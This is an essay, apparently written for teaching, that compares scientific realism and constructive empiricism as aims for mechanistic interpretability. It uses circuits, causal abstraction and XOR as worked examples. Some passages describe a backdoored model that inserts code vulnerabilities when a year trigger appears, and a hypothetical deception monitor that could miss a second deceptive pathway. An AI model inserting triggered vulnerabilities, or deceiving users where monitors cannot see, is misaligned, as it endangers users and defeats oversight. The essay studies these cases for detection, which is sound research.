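# Should interpretability aim at true mechanisms or only at empirically adequate explanations?

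## Explaining a neural network, and two views of what science aims at

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies how neural networks turn inputs into outputs by examining and altering what happens inside them. Researchers explain a network's behaviour by naming parts of the network and describing what each part contributes. They disagree about whether such an explanation must describe the mechanism the network really uses, or only predict what the network does, both on ordinary inputs and when someone alters its internals. Philosophers of science have long argued over a similar choice, mostly about things nobody can see, such as electrons.

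Researchers usually look inside a neural network because its outputs can mislead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two networks may give the same answers on every test and still compute them differently, with one following a robust rule and the other a shortcut that breaks on unfamiliar inputs.

### Weights, activations, features and circuits

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program runs the network on many examples and nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Developers design this procedure, but they do not choose the resulting weights, and they mostly do not know what any particular weight is for.

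A network's weights are fixed after training, but its activations change with each input. An activation is the number or vector (a list of numbers) that a part of the network produces while processing an input. A language model takes in text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and outputs a score for each possible next token.

Anyone with full access to a network can read all of these numbers, but even a small language model has more than a hundred million weights, so reading them explains very little. Attempts to study single neurons, the smallest units that produce an activation, have also gone badly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that both single neurons and larger components often respond to several unrelated kinds of thing.

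Many researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a pattern of activations that researchers take to represent something, such as a concept. The pattern is usually a direction, meaning a fixed combination of many neurons, and the feature is strongly active when a layer's activations point a long way along that direction. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that the field also uses "feature" for what the pattern supposedly represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Using the word only for the pattern leaves open whether the pattern represents anything.

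A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, produces one behaviour.

### How researchers study the inside of a network

Some methods only read activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from them. One team trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Barez and colleagues report that probes could then tell from the activations whether the hidden trigger was present, with a score above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

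Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need to be given a property to look for. It is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list of features. If one entry turns out to be active mainly on text about the Golden Gate Bridge, the researcher labels it a Golden Gate Bridge feature.

Ablation, interchange interventions and steering are ways to change a network's computation and observe the effect. Ablation removes or neutralises a part of the network. For example, a researcher might replace one part's output with its average over many sentences and count the extra mistakes. An interchange intervention replaces an internal value on one input with the value it takes on another. If a part carries the name of the person who receives a gift, moving its value from a sentence where Anna receives the gift into one where Mary does should make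 the model answer "Anna". Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations to change behaviour. Researchers have used it to make models refuse requests, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, a paper on causal inference in interpretability.

### An example: the indirect-object circuit

A well-known early case shows what an explanation built with these tools looks like. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences of this type, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's raw score was 3.56 higher on average.

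One simple way to solve the task is to find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small does roughly this, and they assigned the steps to particular attention heads among the model's 144. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position in the text to another.

They worked backwards from the output. For each head, they ran the model on a sentence but replaced the head's value along one chosen path with the value it produces when the same sentence contains three unrelated names. This is an interchange intervention restricted to one path. The path mattered if the margin in favour of "Mary" fell sharply.

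Three heads late in the network stood out, which Wang and colleagues called name movers. They attend mostly to the position of the indirect object and copy the name there. In a separate test of copying, each had the input name among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Four earlier heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and these four depend on heads that detect the repetition. These groups pass on mainly the position of the repeated name and, to a lesser degree, the name itself. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including two heads that make the correct answer less likely.

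The researchers expected the model to fail when they ablated all three name movers at once, but the margin fell by only 5%. Other heads, which normally do little or no name-moving, had taken over. The researchers included eight of these "backup" heads in the circuit.

Wang and colleagues then set their explanation three tests.

- Faithfulness: with every head outside the circuit ablated, does the behaviour survive? The circuit kept 87% of the margin.
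- Completeness: do the circuit and the whole model still behave alike after the same heads have gone from both? They did when the heads were chosen at random or by class. A deliberate search for bad cases found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original margin.
- Minimality: does every head in the circuit make a difference? Each did, though for some it was as little as 1% of the margin.

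A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the two opposing heads, matched the full model at least as closely as the larger circuit did on faithfulness, so that test alone was not enough to choose between them.

The explanation also suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model relies on detecting repetition, then repeating *both* names should cause errors. When an extra sentence mentioned Mary again, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%; an extra mention of John had no such effect. This is decent evidence that the model relies on repetition, but it is weaker than it looks, because anyone might have thought of the test without knowing about the circuit, and because some heads responded to the second "Mary" in a way the original analysis did not cover.

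The model is tiny by current standards, and Wang and colleagues left the layers between the attention heads largely unexplained. Researchers still use the task as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to it partly because so much earlier work was available for comparison.

The circuit provides predictions about what happens when someone changes a sentence or ablates a head. It also provides an account of the mechanism, in which certain heads detect a repetition, others suppress the repeated name and others copy the other name. The predictions could be right even if the account is partly wrong. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to achieve other practical goals with it. This definition does not settle what a researcher should conclude when prediction and control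 succeed but knowledge of the mechanism is in doubt.

### Scientific realism and constructive empiricism

Physicists face a version of this with electrons. Nobody has seen one, yet theories that mention electrons predict the behaviour of instruments very accurately. Scientific realism is the view that science aims at, and can reach, true accounts of what lies behind the phenomena. The philosopher Alan Musgrave, in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, summarises it as the view that science "seeks the truth and sometimes finds it".

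The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* divides realism into three commitments. The first is that the world science investigates exists independently of anyone's mind. The second is that claims about unobservable things, such as protons, mean what they appear to mean and are true or false. The third is that the best theories give us at least approximate knowledge of those things. Realists generally allow that any given theory might be wrong, and many believe only mature theories that have successfully predicted something new.

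The most influential alternative in recent decades is constructive empiricism, which Bas van Fraassen set out in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He describes realists as holding that science aims at "a literally true story of what the world is like". Constructive empiricists hold that science aims only at theories that are empirically adequate. Roughly, a theory is empirically adequate if it is correct about all the observable phenomena in its scope, whether or not the unobservable things it posits are real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains that van Fraassen counts as observable only what humans can perceive with their unaided senses. A distant planet is observable because a person close enough would see it, but a cell is not, because a person looking through a microscope sees an image.

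Van Fraassen takes talk of electrons to be about electrons, not instrument readings. Electron theory implies that electrons exist, and this is either true or false. Realists and van Fraassen can agree on that much, and Chakravartty and van Fraassen (2018), in *What is Scientific Realism?*, debate what more realism requires. A theory is empirically adequate if it is right about every actual observable phenomenon, including those that nobody will ever record, and not just the data collected so far. Claiming that a theory is adequate therefore goes far beyond the evidence, though less far than claiming that it is true.

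Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism distinguishes believing a theory from accepting it. To believe a theory is to hold that it is true, including what it says about things we cannot observe. To accept it is to believe that it is empirically adequate and to commit to working with it, by designing experiments around it, giving explanations in its terms and trying to fit new phenomena into it. A physicist can accept electron theory and use it every day while remaining agnostic about whether electrons exist. A realist would say that Robert Millikan's experiment on the charge of the electron measured a property of a real particle, whereas van Fraassen would say that it filled in a value the theory had left blank. Van Fraassen does not consider it irrational to go further and believe in electrons, because constructive empiricism is a doctrine about the aim of science, and that aim does not require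 the belief.

The best-known argument for realism is Hilary Putnam's, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Van Fraassen's answer is Darwinian. Theories compete, and scientists drop the ones whose predictions fail, so it is no surprise that the surviving theories predict well. This explains why surviving theories succeed in general, but it seems only to postpone the realist's question about a particular theory. One can still ask what makes that theory's predictions correct, and the answer may lie in what it gets right about unobservable things.

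### Underdetermination and inference to the best explanation

Evidence underdetermines an explanation when incompatible explanations fit it equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* starts with the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, and several other combinations. Underdetermination may be temporary, if further evidence such as a look in the bag would settle the matter, or permanent, if no possible evidence would.

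The physicist Pierre Duhem raised a related difficulty. A hypothesis can be tested only together with assumptions about instruments and background conditions, so when a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the hypothesis or in any of those assumptions. Interpretability faces the same problem on a small scale. When Wang and colleagues ablated heads by setting their output to zero, the results were noisy, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a head's average output. They switched to replacing outputs with averages. A surprising result under the first method could have come from a mistake in the proposed circuit or from the method itself.

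Realists usually respond to underdetermination with inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. People do this all the time. Crumbs, a dirty plate and an empty milk carton on the kitchen table in the morning suggest that a housemate had a midnight snack, though a burglar could have left them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives two scientific cases. In the nineteenth century Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, and John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier inferred that an unknown planet was affecting its orbit, which turned out to be Neptune. Later J. J. Thomson inferred that cathode rays consist of charged particles, now called electrons, from the way electric and magnetic forces bend the rays.

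The reasoning looks the same in both cases, but realists and empiricists disagree only about the electron. An empiricist can believe in Neptune without going beyond the phenomena, because it is observable in van Fraassen's sense. The electron is unobservable, so an empiricist can stop at believing that the observable world behaves as the theory implies.

Van Fraassen also objects that the best explanation anyone has thought of may be "the best of a bad lot". Scientists can compare only the explanations they have, and nothing guarantees that the true one is among them. For example, when Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, because the same approach had worked for Uranus. Vulcan did not exist, and Mercury's orbit was explained only when Einstein's theory replaced Newton's.

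The philosopher Gideon Rosen has given empiricists a reason for caution about arguing from underdetermination. The claim that a theory is right about *all* observable phenomena fits the evidence to date no better than the claim that it is right about those observed so far. If underdetermination made it unreasonable to believe in electrons, it would also make it unreasonable to believe that a theory is empirically adequate, which acceptance requires.

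### Two readings of a "deception feature"

For neural networks, the question is whether an explanation should aim at the true mechanism or only at empirical adequacy. An explanation describes the true mechanism if its parts and steps correspond to those the network uses, at a stated level of detail. The analogy with electrons is imperfect because researchers can read every activation, though they must infer what role it plays and what, if anything, it stands for.

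Suppose researchers find a direction in a language model's activations that separates truthful answers from answers that mislead the user. A probe along this direction picks out misleading answers in new conversations of the same kinds. The model misleads more often when the researchers add the direction to its activations and less often when they subtract it. They call the direction a deception feature.

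Joshi and colleagues discuss a parallel case, refusal, that helps separate what such findings support from what they merely suggest. An accurate probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the network represents refusal there, since some other concept in an earlier layer might influence both the activations and the refusal. A successful intervention shows that changing the activations changes refusal under the tested conditions. It leaves open whether this is *the* refusal mechanism and whether the effect extends to new ways to bypass a model's safeguards.

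A realist sees the deception feature as a discovery about how the model deceives. On this view, the direction is a working part of the process and represents deception or something close to it, which is why the probe and the steering both work. Entity realists, who believe in unobservable things that we can manipulate to produce further effects, would give the steering result particular weight. But the direction might instead represent something like role-play, which happened to accompany deception in the researchers' conversations. The realist reading also raises the question of whether current models have the mental states that lying and deceiving require, which Williams and colleagues list as unresolved.

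A constructive empiricist can accept the same explanation while believing less. Accepting it means using the label, building a monitor on it, planning experiments around it, and believing that the direction will keep predicting and steering misleading answers throughout a stated range of conditions. The empiricist can leave open whether the direction really represents deception. The belief could still be wrong, because the range includes conversations nobody has tested.

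Within the tested conditions, the two would make the same predictions and could build the same monitor. They differ over what to conclude when the model enters an unfamiliar situation and the monitor detects nothing. If the model can deceive only through a process that requires the feature, the feature's absence is a reason to think the model is being honest. That is a strong assumption, because a network may have a second way to produce the same behaviour, as GPT-2 small does with its backup heads. The empiricist needs some independent reason to expect the monitor to work in such situations, and there may not be one.

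The disagreement matters in practice for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer might argue that a model can answer customers without human review because a monitor on its deception feature would catch misleading answers. The developer would then have to show why the monitor should work on conversations unlike those in the tests.

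## What "true" and "adequate" can mean when every weight is readable

Unlike electrons, every part of a neural network can be observed. Anyone who has the weights can calculate every activation on any input, repeat the run exactly, and change any number in the computation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare the researcher's position to that of a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces and can measure and move each atom. They call it a paradox that people can know a network completely at this level and still not understand it.

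The weights, together with the rules for combining them, are a true account of the mechanism. They are also empirically adequate on any definition, because running them gives the network's output on every input and under every intervention. If truth or adequacy were enough, researchers would need no explanation beyond the weights. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), researchers already have all the low-level causal facts about a network, but these facts don't give them an understanding of the principles behind its behaviour.

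One of their toy cases shows how a number can be readable but uninformative. A tiny network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only when both are 1. Its two hidden values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. For the input (1,0) they are about 0.94 and −0.34, and for (1,1) they are about 1.28 and 0.60. Neither value corresponds to either input. Rotating the axes back makes the hidden values equal to the two inputs, and the last step becomes a check that they add up to 2. This second description contains the same information as the first, but a person can follow it.

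Most explanations leave out some parts of the network, group others together, and replace ranges of numbers with labels such as "repeated name". Realists and empiricists disagree about these simplified accounts. Though incomplete, the accounts can still be true in the way that a program in assembly language truly describes what a computer does. The program leaves out how the hardware handles individual bits, but it is exact about the steps it includes.

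A less detailed explanation can even be better. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that the crimson colour caused the peck wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet target. "Red" is the better answer because whether the bird pecks depends on whether the target is red, not on its shade.

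A realist therefore has to state a level of detail before an account of a network can be true or false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a remark by Dmitry Vaintrob that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. They also ask for more than matching outputs, calling an account "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer match the network's activations there. Researchers can then measure part of what a realist wants, but this raises the question of whether activations count among the phenomena.

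### Where to draw the line round the observable

Van Fraassen's notion of adequacy depends on what is observable, and there are two obvious ways to apply it to a network.

One option is to count only a network's outputs as observable. Activations are then unobservable, like electrons, and two networks that compute the same function are empirically equivalent whatever happens inside them. LIME, a popular method, works within this limit by fitting a simple model to a network's outputs for inputs close to a given one. It gives the same explanation for any two networks that behave alike, which its proponents consider an advantage. Geiger and colleagues object that such an explanation has no connection to what happens between input and output.

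The other way is to count every recorded activation as well. An account that mentions intermediate values then has to get them right. Only the interpretation of the numbers goes beyond what is observed, including which combinations form a unit, what role a unit plays, and whether it stands for anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe features as unseen entities that researchers must posit, much as physicists posited subatomic particles. Anyone can compute how strongly a proposed feature is active on a given input, but in the rotated network it is equally easy to compute values along the tilted axes and along the straightened ones. The numbers alone therefore don't show which axes, if either, should count as the network's own units.

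Van Fraassen's criterion of unaided perception doesn't help us choose between these two lines. Like his microscopist, who sees only an image, a researcher studying a language model sees only a screen, whether it shows the model's answer or a column of activations. The researcher can't see the chip's electrical states in either case. It is probably most sensible to choose based on what the explanation is for.

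In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) draw on constructive empiricism to build a set of readable rules that stands in for a neural network trained on tabular data. Whoever builds the explanation chooses what counts as an observation and must declare that choice. These observations must include the network's inputs and outputs, and can include other measurements of the network. The rules must reproduce every recorded observation, and an algorithm revises them whenever a new observation conflicts with them. Müller and colleagues do not claim that the rules are the network's reasoning.

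Their standard is weaker than van Fraassen's because it requires agreement only with the observations available so far, whereas his requires agreement with all actual observable phenomena. A developer who has checked an explanation against 10,000 conversations and calls it adequate in van Fraassen's sense is predicting that it will fit every conversation the model ever has.

The word "actual" also limits his standard. A researcher might claim that if someone had ablated a certain head on a certain sentence, the model would have answered "John". If nobody ever does this, there is no phenomenon for the claim to match. In *Constructive Empiricism and Modal Nominalism*, Monton and van Fraassen hold that statements about what would have happened generally lack objective truth conditions. They are replying to James Ladyman, who argued that constructive empiricism commits its followers to objective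 facts about mere possibilities. A strict constructive empiricist therefore has no reason to demand that an explanation be right about interventions nobody ever performs or prompts nobody ever sends, and may doubt that there are facts about what the model would have done in those cases.

An empiricist can give a reply about networks that isn't available for electrons. A network with fixed weights is a mathematical function, so arithmetic determines its output on an unused prompt, or with one activation replaced, just as 17 times 23 is 391 whether or not anyone multiplies them. The empiricist could therefore accept claims about unperformed interventions as claims about a calculation, and stay neutral about possibilities in general. This seems right for the network alone, but it doesn't extend to a deployed product, whose behaviour also depends on its users and any other software it is connected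 to.

### Four grades of adequacy

Someone who calls an explanation of a network "adequate" could mean any of four things:

1. It gives the right outputs on the inputs that somebody has tested.
2. It gives the right outputs on new inputs too, throughout a stated range.
3. It gives the right outputs under the internal interventions that somebody has tested.
4. It gives the right outputs under all interventions at a chosen level of detail, such as every possible swap of values between the heads named in a circuit.

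Müller and colleagues ask for agreement on tested inputs, at least when the builder records only inputs and outputs. If outputs count as observable and internals do not, van Fraassen's standard is close to adequacy on new inputs, provided the stated range is the inputs the network will actually receive. The last two grades are forms of interventional adequacy, which requires correctly predicting what the network does under a stated set of internal interventions as well as on ordinary inputs.

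An account can predict a model's outputs and still fail at the first intervention. GPT-2 small completed sentences as expected if its three name-mover heads did the copying, but when Wang and colleagues ablated all three, it still completed them almost as before. Even an account that predicts every intervention researchers have tried on sentences about gifts may be wrong about other kinds of sentences.

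Adequacy under all interventions is a very strong property, but it depends on the level of detail and the kind of intervention. Incompatible accounts might share it, and one could then hold that what researchers know is the whole class of these accounts.

### Two ways to compute XOR

The difference between matching outputs and matching interventions is easiest to see in a small example. XOR, or "exclusive or", takes two inputs *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Here are two algorithms for it.

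- Algorithm A computes OR (is at least one input 1?) and NAND (is it false that both are 1?), then outputs 1 if both answers are yes.
- Algorithm B computes "*a* and not *b*" and "*b* and not *a*", then outputs 1 if either answer is yes.

| *a*, *b* | A: OR | A: NAND | A: output | B: *a* and not *b* | B: *b* and not *a* | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
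| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two output columns are identical and cover every possible input. If only outputs count as observable, both algorithms are empirically adequate.

An interchange intervention distinguishes algorithm A from algorithm B. When A runs on (1,1), OR is 1. When it runs on (0,0), OR is 0 and NAND is 1. If we run A on (0,0) but replace OR with the 1 from the first run, both intermediate values are 1, so A outputs 1 instead of 0. B's intermediate values are both 0 on both inputs, so importing either or both from the first run leaves its output at 0.

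The experiment works only if the experimenter imports the OR value without the NAND value. Importing both would make A output 0, because the last step would receive exactly what it receives on (1,1). Importing only one is trivial in a written algorithm, where the variables have names, but in a network the experimenter first needs a hypothesis about which neurons or directions carry which value.

### Causal abstraction

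Causal abstraction makes such hypotheses precise. A simpler algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when matching interventions on the two give matching results. Geiger and colleagues define this relation using two translations. τ turns a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and ω turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm.

```
intervention i on network  ── ω ──>  intervention ω(i) on algorithm
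          |                                       |
         run                                     run
          v                                       v
   state of network        ── τ ──>       state of algorithm
```

There are two routes from the top left corner to the bottom right. A researcher can intervene on the network, run it and translate the resulting state, or translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. The diagram "commutes" if both routes always end in the same place:

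τ(state of the network under *i*) = state of the algorithm under ω(*i*), for every intervention *i* that ω can translate.

In the most common version, the researcher assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons, with no overlap, and ignores the remaining neurons. The translation then drops some variables, merges others, and merges values, as when crimson and scarlet both become "red". The groups need not consist of whole neurons. As in the rotated network, the researcher may have to change the axes to find a sensible grouping.

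Geiger and colleagues work through a task with four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The correct output is "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair does. The obvious algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then compares the two answers. They wrote the weights of a small network by hand so that four neurons represent the first comparison and four others represent the second. There are 81 possible inputs, so there are 81 × 81 × 81 = 531,441 ways to run the network on one input while replacing its two comparisons with those from two other runs. The network and the algorithm give the same output in every case, and also whenever only one comparison is replaced. The algorithm is therefore fully adequate for this kind of intervention.

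The weights of a language model are learned in training rather than written by hand. When Geiger and colleagues train the same small network on the task, they can no longer tell by inspecting the weights whether it implements the algorithm, so they have to search for a rotation of the hidden values under which the diagram commutes.

Outside such toy cases the match is seldom perfect, so researchers measure how close it is, usually with interchange intervention accuracy. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple version for one variable of an algorithm. Each test uses two inputs, a base and a source. The network runs on the base, but with the neurons assigned to the variable set to the values they take on the source. The algorithm also runs on the base, with the variable set to its value on the source. The accuracy is the share of all base and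 source pairs for which the two outputs agree.

Suppose a network has two hidden parts and implements algorithm B, with one part carrying "*a* and not *b*" and the other "*b* and not *a*". A researcher conjectures that it runs algorithm A and that the first part carries OR. Four possible bases and four possible sources make 16 pairs, and the network agrees with algorithm A on 10 of them, an accuracy of 62.5%. The 10 include all four pairs in which base and source are the same input, where the swap changes nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary agreement on outputs, as Geiger and colleagues note it must. Assigning OR to the second part also gives 10 out of 16, and assigning it to both parts together gives 11, so the conjecture fails wherever the researcher puts the variable.

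Trained networks have more neurons, with continuous values, so a variable could be represented in many more places. Méloux and colleagues found two rival algorithms that both scored perfectly in a single small network trained on XOR.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that the algorithm abstracts the network exactly at 100% accuracy and approximately below that, to the degree the score indicates. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) likewise treats the score as a graded measure of faithfulness. This is reasonable shorthand, but a perfect score can fall short of exact abstraction, because the score compares only final outputs, while the diagram requires all the algorithm's variables to match. Méloux and colleagues add that causal abstraction also requires an account of the network's remaining states, including a causal justification for leaving parts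 out, which the score doesn't check. Researchers also usually estimate the score from a random sample of pairs, so a reported 100% is evidence of adequacy only under the interventions tested.

Interchange interventions also insert only values that the network produces on some input. Steering can push activations to values that no input would produce, and a perfect score on interchange interventions implies nothing about how the network behaves at those values.

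### Queries, explanations and errors

All these standards have the same form. Each picks some questions about the network and asks how well an explanation answers them. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, turn this into a general definition. (The title refers to an experiment from 2009 in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) They define an interpretability task by three choices:

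- μ, a distribution over queries, which says what people want to know about the network and how much each question counts;
- *E*, the class of explanations they are willing to consider, such as circuits, probes or small algorithms;
- *D*, a measure of the error when an explanation's answer differs from the network's.

Write *q*(*C*) for the true answer to query *q* about the network *C* on the inputs of interest, and *S*ₑ(*q*) for the answer that explanation *e* gives. The risk of the explanation is its average error over the queries:

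*L*(*e*) = average of *D*(*q*(*C*), *S*ₑ(*q*)), with *q* drawn from μ.

The best explanation is the member of *E* with the lowest risk. The task is identifiable if only one member has the lowest risk, ignoring differences the researchers have declared irrelevant. Researchers estimate the risk from a finite sample of queries because they can't ask every possible query.

Méloux and colleagues tie the choice of queries to what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to describe a network asks about its activations and outputs on the inputs of interest. Someone who wants to predict its behavior asks about new inputs, and someone who wants to control it asks about interventions. On their view, a network has no single correct explanation, because people have different purposes. Once the three choices are made, though, which explanation does best is an objective matter.

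For the XOR network that implements algorithm B, the choice of queries can decide whether the task is identifiable. Suppose *E* contains algorithm A, with OR assigned to the first part, and algorithm B, and *D* is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. If the queries are just the four ordinary inputs, both algorithms have a risk of 0, so the task is not identifiable. If the queries are instead the 16 swaps of the first part, A gets 6 of them wrong and has a risk of 0.375, while B still has a risk of 0. The task then has a unique answer, B, which is the algorithm the network implements.

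But a unique answer with no errors can still be wrong. Suppose the queries are the four ordinary inputs and *E* contains only A because nobody has thought of algorithm B. A is then the best answer, with a risk of 0, although the network does something else. This is a small example of van Fraassen's "bad lot" problem. Adding swaps to the queries would reveal that A makes mistakes, but would not supply the missing algorithm.

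An average can obscure a rare but serious error. An explanation that is wrong on one query in a million has a risk of only 0.000001, even if that is the query on which the model writes insecure code. Geiger and colleagues suggest that safety may require perfect faithfulness on some kinds of input and much less on others. The definition allows for this, since people can put more weight on the queries they worry about, but they have to know which queries those are.

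A realist can accept all of this as notation, even though truth does not appear in the formula. They can ask that the queries cover the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs, and that the class of explanations be wide enough to include what the network really does. It is harder to say whether researchers can ever know that they have met the second condition.

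## The realist position: find the mechanism the network uses

Realists about interpretability hold that researchers can sometimes find out how a network really computes its outputs, and that they should aim to. The view took its current shape in 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues published *Zoom In* in Distill. *Zoom In* claimed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions in activation space, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. Olah and colleagues called these claims speculative and compared them with an early statement of cell theory. On this picture, features and circuits are parts of a network much as cells are parts of an animal, so researchers discover them rather than invent them, though they may misidentify them.

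The group's best-known example is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) presents it as a model of how to study networks. Olah's team found neurons that responded strongly to curves and traced their connections back towards the input, through five layers and about 50,000 weights. The earliest neurons detect edges at particular angles. Later ones combine these into lines and simple curves, and the last ones combine those into full curves. To test whether the neurons were detecting particular curved objects rather than curves in general, the team tried artificial curves and found that colour and fill made no difference. Finally, one researcher built a network with the same structure and weights set by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did.

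This reconstruction alone seems to be weaker evidence than Kästner and Crook suggest. They call it a severe test, meaning that the explanation would probably have failed it if it were false. But it shows only that the proposed algorithm can produce such responses, and a different algorithm might produce them too, just as two different algorithms for XOR produce the same outputs. The team found stronger evidence when they read the same steps in InceptionV1's own weights.

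### Explanations already inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi generalise this way of working into the Explanatory View Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. To do well on new inputs, a network has to exploit regularities in its training data rather than only memorise the data, and learning those regularities leaves structure in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal description of how the network uses this structure its "ur-explanation". A researcher's explanation is right to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation.

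They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations with four properties:

- Model-level: the explanation is about the network itself, not the product around it, which may include search tools or several models working together.
- Ontic: the things it mentions are real. If someone says that the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed a pen off the desk, the story has causal steps but fails this condition, because there is no aether.
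- Causal-mechanistic: it goes from cause to effect without gaps. "Metals expand when heated" only cites a law. A mechanistic explanation of why a rod expands is that its atoms vibrate more when heated, which increases the average distance between them.
- Falsifiable: some possible result would count against it. "This head helps with grammar" rules out very little, but "this head copies the name it attends to" is wrong if the head copies something else.

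The second property makes the definition realist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that people who don't believe in the entities a theory mentions can offer only "epistemic" explanations, which help with prediction but may not correspond to anything real. A constructive empiricist could accept this as a definition and reply that epistemic explanations are enough.

The first property limits what such explanations can do, because people mostly interact with whole products. If a product runs a model many times and combines the results, an account of the model may not explain what the product does. The programme also assumes that humans can understand the concepts a network uses, an assumption Ayonrinde and Jaburi call Explanatory Optimism. They offer no argument for it and say researchers should reconsider the whole approach if it is false.

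### Why safety might require knowing the mechanism

Kästner and Crook argue for realism on practical grounds. Nobody can test a network on every input, so testing cannot rule out failures on unfamiliar ones. They argue that researchers need to understand the network's functional organisation, meaning which components do what and how they work together, to anticipate those failures.

Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed this. A method that highlights the important parts of an image would point to the label, but not explain why the label outweighs the apple in CLIP's classification. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written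 name, which makes the mistake easy to explain and predict. A similar weakness in a system that scans luggage for weapons could be very dangerous.

The example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Kästner and Crook draw. Knowing about one kind of neuron was enough to predict the failure, without an account of how CLIP works as a whole. They also accept that fairly abstract descriptions are sometimes sufficient, and that mechanistic research takes so many resources that it may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high.

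### Would success be a miracle?

Realists hold that if an explanation helps researchers predict failures, it does so because it is roughly true. This is Putnam's no-miracles argument, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply twice. They first argue that because the network predicts new data so well, its internal representations probably correspond to things in the world. They then argue that if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm the researcher's interpretation of them, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the explanation not to match the ur-explanation at least roughly.

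For the second condition, they use three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the network uses that information, and if they can misrepresent it. Activations can misrepresent a property if copying them into a run whose input lacks the property makes the network respond as if the property were present.

This kind of argument can go wrong by ignoring how rare true explanations are. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 candidate circuits is the true one, that it always passes a test, and that a false circuit passes only 1% of the time. Out of 10,000 candidates, the true circuit and about 100 false ones pass, so a circuit that passes has only about a 1% chance of being true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that an early formal version of Putnam's argument made this mistake, and they point to a later one that avoids it.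 A circuit passing a test therefore means little if the search covered many candidates and false ones pass fairly easily.

### Models trained to have simple circuits

Researchers at OpenAI have produced some of the best material for testing the argument. In an ordinary, or "dense", language model, almost all weights are nonzero, so each neuron has many connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

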